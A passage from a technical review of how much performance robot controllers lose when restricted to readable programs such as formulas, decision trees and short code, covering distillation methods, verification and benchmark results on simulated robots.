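# The performance cost of restricting robot control to programs

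## What is a programmatic policy, and what could it cost?

A robot's controller is the software that turns sensor readings into movement. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote controllers by hand, as explicit programs that combined perception, geometry, planning and feedback. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks as controllers, but a network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers that people can't interpret just by reading them. Some engineers therefore restrict the controller to a form that people can read and check, such as a formula, a decision tree or a short piece of source code. This restriction may reduce performance, because the best rule for the job may not fit that form, or may fit it but be very hard to find. The size of the loss, its causes and whether it will last are open questions, and the answers have been changing since language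 models began to write robot code.

### The control loop

A robot works in a loop. Its sensors produce an observation (camera images, joint angles, the distance to a wall), the controller computes an action (a motor torque, a target position for the hand), the robot moves, and the sensors produce a new observation. The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into its next action. A policy can also keep a memory. *Embodied Turing Machines* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a program that covers three coloured cubes with cups and then uncovers them in a fixed order of colour. The cups hide the colours from the cameras, so the program stores each colour in a variable before covering the cubes.

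To score policies, researchers attach a reward to every step, a number that is high when things go well. The *return* is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish. Starting positions and physics vary between episodes, so the usual quantity of interest is the expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 1$, the return is the total reward. Work on robot arms often uses a cruder score, 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it does not, so the expected return is the success rate.

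*Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial and error. The robot acts and collects rewards, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the return. *Imitation learning* trains a policy on demonstrations, which pair observations with the actions an expert took. *Distillation* is imitation learning in which a simpler policy learns to copy the actions of a trained policy.

Each of these methods searches only within a *policy class*, the set of policies it is allowed to choose from. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of class. A fixed neural network architecture defines a class of *neural policies*, one for each setting of the network's weights. *Programmatic policies* are the programs that can be written in a fixed, small programming language, and the class contains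 all of them.

### From a formula to a vision-language-action model

The simplest programmatic policy is a linear formula, which multiplies each reading by a fixed number and adds up the results. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, give one for the cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart slides left and right to keep a hinged pole upright:

```
score = -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle - 2.3*angular_velocity
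push left if score > 0, otherwise push right
```

Anyone with a pocket calculator can work out its next move. A decision tree does without the arithmetic. It compares one reading at a time with a threshold and ends in a leaf, which holds an action. For the same cart, with made-up thresholds:

```
if angle > 0.02: push right
else: push right if angular_velocity > 0.3, otherwise push left
```

Control engineers more often reach for a PID controller, which drives a measured quantity towards a target. It starts from the error, the target minus the measurement, and adds up three terms. The proportional term (P) grows with the present error. The integral term (I) grows with the error accumulated over past steps, which removes a steady offset. The derivative term (D) responds to how fast the error is changing, which damps overshoot. A switching PID controller chooses between several of these. Verma,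 Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, show one for the accelerator of a simulated racing car:

```
if -0.011 < track_position < 0.011: PID(rpm, target=0.45, P=3.54, I=0.03, D=53.39)
else:                               PID(rpm, target=0.39, P=3.54, I=0.03, D=53.39)
```

The strategy is plain to see: aim for a higher engine speed near the middle of the track and ease off elsewhere.

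A state machine adds modes. It takes one fixed action in each mode and jumps to another mode when a condition holds. Rajabpour and colleagues describe a state machine for getting a car out of a tight parking space, and a simplified version of its core is:

```
mode 1: forward, steer left;  if gap_ahead <= 0.30, switch to mode 2
mode 2: reverse, steer right; if gap_behind is small, switch to mode 1
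```

Further modes straighten the car once it is clear.

At the top of the range stands a full programming language, with loops, variables and functions. A Python program for a robot arm seldom commands the motors directly. It calls *primitives*, ready-made perception or motion functions (the names here are invented):

```
cube = find_object("red cube")
pick(cube); place(cube, on="shelf")
```

Researchers call this arrangement *code as policy*, and a language model now usually writes the program. A *coding agent* is a language model that writes code, runs it and revises it over many steps. The primitives vary greatly in how much they do. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tools for testing such agents, gives some agents a single function for a whole manoeuvre and others only the functions needed to build it, such as one that outlines a named object in an image and one that solves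 for joint angles. A program's *perception interface* is the set of functions and variables through which it gets information about the scene. Under the usual rule, stated in *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026), the program uses perception functions to help turn each observation into calls to motion functions, and never reads the simulator's internal state. Many perception functions contain a neural network, so a policy written as a program can still be partly neural.

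It also matters when the code stops changing. The agent in *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) develops a program by practicing on the robot, and the researchers then freeze it. The decision rules stay fixed, and only the values they compute change with the scene. In other systems, a language model writes new code while the robot is moving. The policy then includes the language model, so the current script alone does not determine what the robot will do next.

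A neural policy can look just as short:

```
hidden = relu(W1 @ observation + b1)
action = W2 @ hidden + b2
```

`W1`, `W2`, `b1` and `b2` are tables of trained numbers, `@` multiplies a table by a list of readings, and `relu` replaces negative values with zero. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a much larger network, trained on robot data, that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions:

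```
motion = vla(camera_images, "put the bowl in the drawer")
robot.execute(motion)
```

*Model predictive control* (MPC) doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It uses an explicit physics model to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. Engineers can read the model and the objective, but the code contains no explicit rule for which action follows which observation.

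### Program, readable, provable

A programmatic policy encodes its behaviour in symbols that a person can follow, rather than in trained weights. Being written in Python does not make a policy programmatic, since the two neural snippets are also valid Python. The distinction is a matter of degree, because the racing controller has tuned constants too. People tend to confuse program form with readability and verifiability, but a policy can have any one of these three properties without the others.

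The most useful test of readability is what Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. By that test, no class of model is inherently readable. Lipton argues that a long rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start from trees with up to 1,024 leaves. If a tree of that maximum size is balanced, a patient person can trace the ten comparisons that lead to any one action, but understanding the whole policy means holding 1,023 comparisons in mind. Such a tree is a program but is hardly readable, which is why Ringer and Tokic ask for policies "compact enough to read and simulate, not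 only explicit in form".

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measure the effort of tracing one decision separately from the effort of reading the whole policy. They rewrite every policy, including neural networks, as plain sequential Python, then use the time needed to compute one action as a proxy for tracing effort and the file size as a proxy for reading effort. The number of leaves in a decision tree, a more common measure, is also a proxy. None of these measures establishes that a given engineer understands a given controller.

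A policy is verifiable when software can prove that a stated property holds for every input in some range, not just for the inputs tested. Trees suit this well because each path from root to leaf is a list of simple inequalities that an automatic solver can handle. Proving a claim such as "the pole never falls" also requires equations for how the world moves, because the claim depends on the world as well as the policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proved a claim of this kind for a cart-pole tree, over ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. Kohler and colleagues also verify some small neural networks, and cite theory that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

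So the thousand-leaf decision tree may be possible to prove things about but unreadable, while a ten-line script that calls a vision network is readable but very hard to prove anything about. Being readable or provable doesn't make a policy correct. In *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey of robots run by general-purpose models, Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) write, "Code is a representation, not a guarantee." A program runs just as smoothly when it is built on a wrong assumption.

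The main reason to give up performance for a programmatic policy is that a program is easier to inspect and repair. Hu and colleagues found that a bowl held by its rim slipped when the robot carried it fast, and one line of code that capped the carrying speed fixed this. Bastani and colleagues used a proof to find a case in which a decision tree would lose a toy version of the video game Pong. They added one node at the top of the tree, ran the proof again and found no further case. An equivalent repair to a neural policy usually requires more data and more training, with no assurance that the rest of its behaviour will stay the same. The other reason is certification. An assessor may have to approve a *safety function*, which is a part of a machine's control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as a protective stop. A page of logic gives the assessor something definite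 to examine.

### The interpretability tax and its parts

The *interpretability tax* is the whole performance cost of insisting on a programmatic policy: the best neural return minus the return of the program actually found. (The name is slightly generous, since a developer can pay the tax and end up with the thousand-leaf tree.) Four numbers are enough to take it apart:

- $N$, the return of the best neural policy;
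- $B$, the highest return that any program in the allowed class could reach with *oracle state*, the exact object positions known to a simulator, in place of sensor readings;
- $O$, the return of the program actually found, when it too receives oracle state;
- $M$, the return of that same program on measured state, which is all it would have on a real robot.

The tax is $N - M$. Subtracting and adding back $B$ and $O$ changes nothing, so

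$$N - M = \underbrace{(N - B)}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{(B - O)}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{(O - M)}_{\text{perception}}$$

The *representation gap* is performance lost because no program in the allowed class can express the better behaviour. For example, if the class permits only one PID controller with one target, the program cannot aim for different engine speeds on two parts of the track, however well it is tuned. A richer language narrows the gap. With no limit on program length, the gap would vanish, because a program could spell out a whole neural network line by line. A representation gap therefore means little without a stated program class and size limit. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling jobs, explains that deeper programs allow stronger policies but large ones are hard for people to understand, and its method stops at a depth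 of four.

The *search gap* is performance lost because a good program exists but nobody found it. Neural networks have a great advantage in training because a small change to a weight makes a small change to behaviour, so an algorithm can work out which way to adjust every weight at once. Swapping one sensor for another in a program, or deleting a branch, is an abrupt change that gives the algorithm no slope to follow. Each candidate program must also be tested by running it in an environment, which takes a lot of computation (*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search*, 2022). One workaround trains a weighted blend of many programs as if it were a network, then keeps only the most likely program. *DiPRL* warns that the discarded branches may have contributed to performance, and that further tuning may not recover what was lost.

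The *perception gap* is the performance lost because the program's measurements of the state are incomplete or wrong. For example, a robot with correct grasping logic may still miss a mug because its vision code placed the mug two centimetres too far to the left.

In an invented example, a robot puts mugs on a shelf, and its return is the number of successes in 100 attempts. The best neural policy scores 90. The best possible program with oracle state would score 84. The program that a coding agent wrote scores 76 with oracle state and 61 with cameras. The tax is 90 − 61 = 29, made up of 6 for representation (90 − 84), 8 for search (84 − 76) and 15 for perception (76 − 61). A developer with these numbers would work on the vision code first and leave the programming language unchanged.

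Real experiments seldom produce all four numbers. Most report only the equivalents of the 90 and the 61, so a reader who sees a shortfall of 29 cannot tell whether programs are the wrong tool or the camera was badly calibrated. In simulation, researchers can easily measure the effect of perception by running the same program twice, once on measured state and once on oracle state. The difference in performance is that program's perception gap. Hu and colleagues make this comparison for their library of robot code. Fu and colleagues include a test setting with true object positions to distinguish program faults from vision errors. The gap depends on the program, though. A program that measures again before each grasp and retries after a miss will lose less performance with the same bad camera.

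The remaining 14 points in the example come from representation and search, which are much harder to separate. Verma and colleagues use the term "distillation gap" for the shortfall of a program copied from a network, and it covers both. Separating them requires $B$, the score of the best program that could exist. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the theory for gridworlds, where an agent moves about a grid of cells, including whether a given language contains an optimal program and how long that program must be. For a physical robot, we generally have only a lower bound on $B$, which is the score of the best program written so far. If somebody wrote a mug program tomorrow that scored 82 with oracle state, we would learn that at least 6 of the 14 points were due to search. Failed searches therefore cannot prove that no program can do a task, and each better program can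 weaken the evidence for that claim.

The terms can also be negative. A neural policy that works from images may score below a program that receives exact positions. The representation term is then negative, because it also includes the effect of the program's better information. The whole tax is negative if the program on measured state outscores the best network. In practice, the "best" network is the best one that somebody has trained, so if that network is weak, the tax looks smaller than it is.

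## How much does a decision tree lose against the network it copies?

Decision trees give the clearest measure of how much performance is lost by making a controller interpretable. In most experiments, the tree and the network receive the same exact readings from a simulator, so any shortfall comes from what the tree can express or how it was learned, not from differences in perception. On textbook problems such as the cart-pole, trees lose almost nothing. On simulated running robots, trees with up to 1,024 leaves have lost about half of the network's return. The limited size of the tree and the way it learns from the network could both contribute to that loss.

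### How a tree learns from a network

The simplest kind of distillation is *behaviour cloning*. The trained network (the teacher) controls the robot for many episodes, and the researchers record every observation together with the teacher's action. A standard algorithm then grows a tree (the student) from those pairs. At each node, it picks the reading and the threshold that best separate the recorded actions, and it stops when the tree reaches a size limit.

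A cloned tree does badly once it reaches states its teacher didn't visit. A good cart-pole teacher rarely lets the pole lean far, so the recording has few examples of how to recover from a bad lean. When the tree makes a small mistake, the pole leans further than it ever did under the teacher. The tree has no training data for that state, so it will probably make another mistake, which takes it even further from the states it was trained on.

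*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper bound on this loss. Suppose the tree picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the network visits, an episode lasts $T$ steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode is at most $T\varepsilon$, and one mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps, so the extra loss can reach $T^2\varepsilon$. With $T = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a tree that copies 99.9% of the network's actions correctly can still spoil 40 steps per episode, and losses this large do occur in some problems.

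Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Let the teacher drive, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree drive, and look up the teacher's action for every state that the tree reaches.
3. Add these pairs to all the earlier data and fit a new tree to the whole set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

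The training data now include the student's own mistakes, each paired with the teacher's correction. The bound on extra spoiled steps becomes $uT\varepsilon$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon$ is now measured on states that the students visited, and $u$ is the most steps that one wrong action can spoil if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If the teacher can always recover within five steps, $u$ is at most 5 and the bound falls from 40 spoiled steps to 1, plus the constant. If the teacher can't recover from a wrong action, $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than for cloning.

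These bounds count each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice between left and right. Motor torque is continuous, so a tree's torque will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that imitation error can then grow exponentially with episode length, even when the physical system is stable. It also offers preliminary evidence that expert data with good coverage of the states avoids the problem. The problem appears to be milder with discrete actions, according to the review of earlier work in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

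In 2018, Bastani and colleagues added a refinement that they named VIPER. DAgger treats all mistakes alike, although in Pong it hardly matters where the paddle is while the ball is far away, and matters a great deal as the ball arrives. VIPER weights each state by what is at stake there:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the return the teacher can expect from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot first takes action $a$ and the teacher then takes over. The weight $w(s)$ is the return lost if that first action is the worst possible one. Before fitting each tree, VIPER resamples the data so that states appear in proportion to $w(s)$, so the tree uses its limited number of leaves mostly on states where a mistake can lose a lot of return.

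An example from the same paper shows that a more accurate copy of the teacher can earn a lower return. An agent in a corridor should walk left and turn off at one cell to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher only at that cell but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches a nearly equal reward at the far end. In Atari Pong, with ball and paddle positions as inputs, a perfect score required a tree of 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with DAgger.

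VIPER's advantage seems to shrink when the trees must be small. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) found that a simpler distillation method did about as well as VIPER for small, readable trees, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports the same.

### What the copies lose

Kohler and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in 2025. They took trained networks for eight classic control tasks, four robots in the MuJoCo simulator, and four Atari games in which the policy receives object positions instead of pixels. They distilled each network into 15 kinds of student: a linear formula, ordinary trees of 4 to 128 nodes, oblique trees of the same sizes (which compare a weighted sum of readings, rather than a single reading, with a threshold), and very small networks. Repeated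 runs produced roughly 40,000 policies, with 35,000 for classic control, 5,000 for MuJoCo and only 400 for Atari.

On classic control tasks, the students almost always matched their teachers, and small networks tended to do best. On the MuJoCo robots, the average student did worse than its teacher, even with DAgger, the best copying method there. The average student also did worse than its teacher on Atari, where trees tended to beat the other classes of student. These averages pool all 15 kinds of student, so very small networks contribute to the shortfall on the robots as well as trees.

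Kohler and colleagues conclude that no class of policy offers the best trade-off between return and interpretability on every task. A small network gave the best trade-off for LunarLander, where the policy fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad, while a tree gave the best for Pong. None of the policies trained to copy a network solved Seaquest, a game with 180 input readings. The number of readings was the best single predictor of how complicated a good policy had to be, on both of their measures. Their conclusion is convincing for the classes and measures they tried, but their standard for "solved" is generous. They lowered some thresholds by their own judgement, and they count HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, as solved at a return of 3,000.

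In their 2026 pruning study, Ringer and Tokic allowed much larger trees, with up to 1,024 leaves, and compared each tree with its teacher. The table gives most of their results, along with the number of readings the policy receives. The trees lost almost nothing on two other tasks, both of which involve driving an underpowered car up a hill.

| Task | Readings | Network's return | Tree's return |
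|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| Acrobot | 6 | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| Pendulum | 3 | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLander, continuous engines | 8 | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

The trees lost 44% of the return on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d, another legged robot. Ringer and Tokic think the cap on leaves probably caused the loss. They describe copying as fitting a tree to pairs that the teacher generated. If the trees saw only those pairs, drift may also account for part of the loss.

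The tree's gain on LunarLander is weak evidence in favor of trees, because the teacher's return was only 149 on a task that counts as solved at 200. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher had overfitted. The tree's return of 233 is slightly below the 241 reached by a network that Marton and colleagues trained.

HalfCheetah results show the same effect over time. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues copied a HalfCheetah network into a tree of 9,757 nodes, which scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, a loss of 4%. Ringer and Tokic's tree has roughly a fifth as many nodes and scored higher than both the 2018 tree and its network. The two groups may have used different versions of the simulated robot, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Even so, the 2018 tree probably came close to its network in large part because the network it copied was weak.

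Ringer and Tokic mainly study what happens when a large tree gets smaller. Their best method counts how often the policy passes through each node, deletes the least-visited nodes in batches, runs the policy again, and keeps the cut only if the return stays above a floor. They need the floor because some rarely visited nodes are crucial, which matches VIPER's point about critical states. On most tasks the return falls gradually as the tree shrinks, then drops sharply past a certain size. The decline can be very uneven. On LunarLander with continuous engines, the tree scored 237 with 1,024 leaves, 219 with 654, 138 with 116, and 206 with 32. The spread around each of these averages is about 90 to 165 points, so some of the dip and recovery could be noise. Still, the 32-leaf tree is small enough for a person to read and keeps 78% of the teacher's return.

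A decision tree can match its network's return and still behave differently. In toy Pong, a 31-node tree and the network it copied both had perfect scores in testing, but Bastani and colleagues' proof exposed a case in which the tree loses. The network did not fail in that case, so copying had introduced the fault. In Atari Pong, the researchers calculated how far the readings could shift before the policy changed its action. The calculation took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and was still unfinished after an hour on the other.

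Kohler and colleagues measured how long it takes to verify a policy. They generated 500 random questions per task about whether any state in one range could lead to an action in another, and timed the proofs for those where the answer was no. They timed only small networks, because trees need different software and the times would not have been comparable. Proof time rose steeply with the size of the network, but the experiment doesn't show how trees compare with small or large networks.

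### Why smooth control needs so many leaves

The two robots with large losses have 17 readings each, and geometry suggests why that could be hard for a tree. Each comparison in an ordinary tree tests one reading, so each leaf covers a box defined by one range of values for every reading. The tree outputs the same action everywhere in that box.

Suppose that the ideal action is the mean of $d$ readings, each between 0 and 1,

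$$u = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_d}{d}$$

and the tree must stay within an error $e$ of it everywhere. Take a leaf whose box has sides $s_1, \dots, s_d$. From the lowest corner of the box to the highest, $u$ rises by $(s_1 + \dots + s_d)/d$, which is the average side. One constant can be within $e$ of both ends only if the average side is at most $2e$. For a given average, the product of the sides is greatest when they are all equal, so the volume of the box is at most $(2e)^d$. Together the boxes must fill a cube of volume 1, so the number of leaves $L$ satisfies

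$$L \ge \left(\frac{1}{2e}\right)^d$$

With $e = 0.05$, a tree needs at least 100 leaves for two readings and at least $10^{17}$ for 17 readings. One line of arithmetic computes the same action exactly, and such linear policies can solve some of the same robot tasks.

Real trees do far better than this. The 2018 HalfCheetah tree had 4,879 leaves. A tree that halved the range of each of the 17 readings once along every branch would need $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ leaves. The robot still ran, even though its tree left out most of the possible distinctions.

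The main reason is that the bound requires accuracy everywhere, while a policy visits only a small part of the space. A running robot's joints move together in a repeating cycle. In the extreme case where all 17 readings rise and fall in unison, any one of them equals the mean, and ten leaves are enough. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, count the states for simulated drones that hunt for targets on a grid. A pair of drones has about $8.8 \times 10^{15}$ conceivable joint states, and they used software to find that only about 160,000 could occur. Tree-learning algorithms benefit from this automatically because they place splits where there are data. Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*,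 go further by growing a tree only at the leaf that differs most from the teacher. Given enough nodes, their trees came closer to the teacher's reward than full trees of the same size.

The bound also assumes that the tree has to imitate a smooth action, which is often untrue. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) gave the pendulum task just two actions, full torque one way or the other, and a tree with 16 leaves came close to the best possible return. Small errors in the action may also reduce the return very little, because the controller can correct for them at the next step. The Swimmer robot takes continuous torques, yet its tree's return was no lower than the network's.

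Better input variables help as well. If the perception interface supplied the mean as a variable, ten leaves would be enough for any number of readings. Farooq and Iqbal's trees, with about 1,800 leaves, matched 78.2% of the network's actions when they received the 14 raw readings. With extra variables such as the distance to the nearest target, trees of the same depth matched 97.9%. The remaining disagreements reduced performance, but by far less than they could have in the worst case. The chance of capturing every target was 43.8% in a probabilistic model built from the trees, against 48.2% for the networks in simulation.

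The derivation shows that a tree can follow a smooth function of many readings only where the readings are strongly related or accuracy is unimportant. It does not predict a 44% loss on HalfCheetah. A faster gait might well make the readings less strongly related and accuracy more important. That would fit the larger gap against the stronger 2026 teacher, but none of these experiments tests this explanation.

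### Training the tree directly

A small tree may be unable to express the network's strategy, however much data it is trained on, even when a simpler strategy that is nearly as good would fit. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) criticizes VIPER on these grounds, arguing that when a tree approximates the network badly, the resulting policy performs badly. The tree can instead be trained directly on the reward, but its thresholds provide no useful gradient, which is the usual obstacle in program search.

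Vos and Verwer get around this by growing a new tree in every round. Their algorithm, decision tree policy optimization (DTPO), starts from a single leaf that picks actions at random. It runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimates, for each action taken, whether the outcome was better or worse than expected. From this it calculates how the action probabilities in each visited state should shift. It then fits a new tree to the shifted probabilities and keeps that tree if the training objective improves. When training ends, DTPO fixes each leaf to its most probable action.

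One comparison tested DTPO, VIPER and two neural methods on 17 small tasks, with trees of at most 16 leaves. A tree had the best average return in four tasks, mostly by slim margins. DTPO and VIPER did about equally well overall but failed on different tasks. VIPER's trees failed where the network they copied failed. On a task of crossing a dangerous three-dimensional grid, that network and VIPER's tree both scored 0, while DTPO scored 49.3 and the better neural method 53.2. On the pendulum, DTPO scored −628, VIPER −207 and the networks about −150, so a better tree existed within the size limit, but DTPO's search did not find it.

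Harder tasks require trees with more leaves to reach near-optimal return. Vos and Verwer needed 4 leaves for the cart-pole, 16 for the pendulum, and between 64 and 128 for a harder version of the cart-pole in which the pole starts hanging down.

Marton and colleagues train the tree by gradient descent, with a method they call SYMPOL that stores the tree as tables of numbers. The policy acts using hard thresholds, like any other decision tree, but the algorithm treats each threshold as a gentle slope when it calculates how to adjust the numbers. The trained tree can therefore run as it is, without a conversion step that could make it perform worse. After pruning, the trees averaged about 50 nodes.

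SYMPOL clearly outperformed small copied trees. On the pendulum it scored −323, compared with −854 for the best copied tree in the same study and −191 for the network. In one gridworld with lava to avoid, it beat the network, 0.953 to 0.760. Marton and colleagues argue that trees suit gridworlds like this because the inputs are categories, but concede that SYMPOL may not be ideal for tasks that model physical relationships. On LunarLander it averaged −57, compared with 241 for the network.

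The small size of the trees probably doesn't explain that last gap. Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree for the lander had 32 leaves (63 nodes) and averaged 206. Unlike SYMPOL's tree, it controlled the engines continuously, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that trees of about this size can land the craft and that SYMPOL's search failed to find them. Direct training has thus removed some of the loss due to copying, but it has its own search problem. These studies did not test DTPO or SYMPOL on HalfCheetah or Walker2d, the tasks where copied trees lose the most.

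For small problems, a solver can find the highest-scoring tree of a given size. OMDT, a method from *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), does this by writing the whole task as one large optimization problem. This gives the number $B$ that real experiments usually lack, and it showed that VIPER's trees do not make the best trade-off between size and return. However, the solver needs a complete table of states and outcomes, so it cannot handle a robot with continuous readings, and the computation grows quickly. *SPOT* (2025) tries to reduce the computation by alternating between scoring the current tree and improving it, which breaks the work into smaller problems.

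A *rule list* is a chain of "if this, do that, otherwise" tests, read from the top until one applies. If each rule tests one reading against a threshold, the list is a lopsided tree, and the leaf count derived above applies to it too. Rules that combine several conditions are more flexible, and any tree can be turned into a list of such rules, with one rule per leaf. Other methods learn policies as logical rules about objects. Marton and colleagues argue that trees are more flexible than these because trees can compare a reading with a threshold, which matters for continuous observations. None of the studies by Marton and colleagues, Vos and Verwer, Kohler and colleagues, or Ringer and Tokic included rule lists in its comparisons, so they don't measure how much performance a rule list loses on the same tasks.

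## Can short formulas control simulated robots as well as networks?

For most of the standard simulated robots, researchers have found a short formula that matches or beats a typical neural policy. HalfCheetah is the main exception. These tasks therefore need little expressive power, and most of the shortfall in ordinary experiments arises because the search fails to find good formulas. However, the formulas with the highest returns tend to fail when the robot's weight or motor strength changes, as do many networks.

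### A table of weights for each robot

HalfCheetah has 17 readings and 6 motors. A linear policy computes each motor's torque as a weighted sum of the readings, so the whole policy is a table of 6 × 17 = 102 weights. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained such tables by a method they call augmented random search (ARS):

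1. Start with a table $M$ full of zeros.
2. Draw $N$ random tables $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$ of the same shape.
3. For each $\delta_k$, run one episode with the weights $M + \nu\delta_k$ and one with $M - \nu\delta_k$, where $\nu$ is a small number. Call the two returns $r_k^+$ and $r_k^-$.
4. Shift $M$ towards the directions that helped, then go back to step 2:

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(r_k^+ - r_k^-\right)\delta_k$$

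Here $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the returns in that round. Each pair of episodes gives a rough estimate of how steeply the return rises in one random direction. The full method also rescales the readings so they vary by similar amounts, and can ignore the least promising directions. Rescaling adds only one constant per motor to the finished formula, bringing HalfCheetah's total to 108 numbers.

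Mania and colleagues compared these linear policies with published results for soft actor-critic (SAC), a leading algorithm for training neural policies. After the same number of simulator steps, the linear policies scored slightly higher than SAC on the one-legged Hopper (3,306 versus about 3,000) and the two-legged Walker2d (4,205 versus about 3,500). They scored slightly lower on the four-legged Ant (2,072 versus about 2,500) and far lower on HalfCheetah (5,024 versus about 11,500).

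The linear policies' figures are averages over three runs, and SAC's are from tests with five. The best run is a better guide to what a class of policies can express, because one success proves that the class contains a good policy. The best linear policies reached 11,389 on Walker2d and 11,600 on Humanoid, higher than any result that Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. But when they repeated the Walker2d training with 100 random seeds, only about 20% of the runs found good weights.

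HalfCheetah provides the best evidence of a representation gap among these robots. Its training was the least sensitive to the random seed, but the best linear policy reached a return of only 6,722. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) reports returns of roughly 10,000 to 17,000 for SAC networks on a later version of the same robot. If most searches do about equally well and all stop far short of the networks, the limit is probably the linear formula itself, although a better search could still find a linear policy that matches them.

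Returns on the other robots can be misleading. Humanoid earns 5 points for each step it stays upright, so it can score almost 5,000 by standing still for 1,000 steps. ARS kept finding policies that did this, so Mania and colleagues removed the survival bonus during training and restored it for the final scores.

### Formulas that hardly use the sensors

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, went further and removed the readings from the formula. Each joint follows a wave:

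$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the target angle of joint $i$, $a_i$ is the size of its swing, $b_i$ is the middle of the swing and $\varphi_i$ is its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, and all the joints share these two speeds. HalfCheetah therefore has 19 numbers to tune: six swing sizes, six midpoints, five timings (the first is fixed at zero) and two speeds. A general-purpose optimizer tunes them by trying values and keeping the ones that work.

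Swimmer, a jointed chain that wriggles through fluid, needs only two tuned numbers, a speed of 0.62 cycles per second and a timing offset of 0.95 cycles:

$$q_1 = \sin(2\pi \cdot 0.62\,t), \qquad q_2 = \sin(2\pi(0.62\,t + 0.95))$$

The table shows average returns over ten training runs of a million steps each. The last column shows results for oscillators that had three times as much training.

| Task | SAC network | Linear policy | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple training |
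|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

The oscillators beat SAC only on Swimmer. With three times the training, they reached between 38% and 78% of SAC's return on the other four tasks. The large gains from extra training show that even a formula with 19 numbers can have a search gap. The oscillators also get help from a separate controller, which reads the joint angles and turns each target angle into a torque. Raffin and colleagues count that controller as part of the robot.

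The oscillators don't read the sensors, so noise added to a single reading didn't affect them, while SAC's performance fell quickly. They also can't react to a push. Small random shoves reduced their returns, and a robot that falls over under their control can't get up.

### Why longer programs are hard to find

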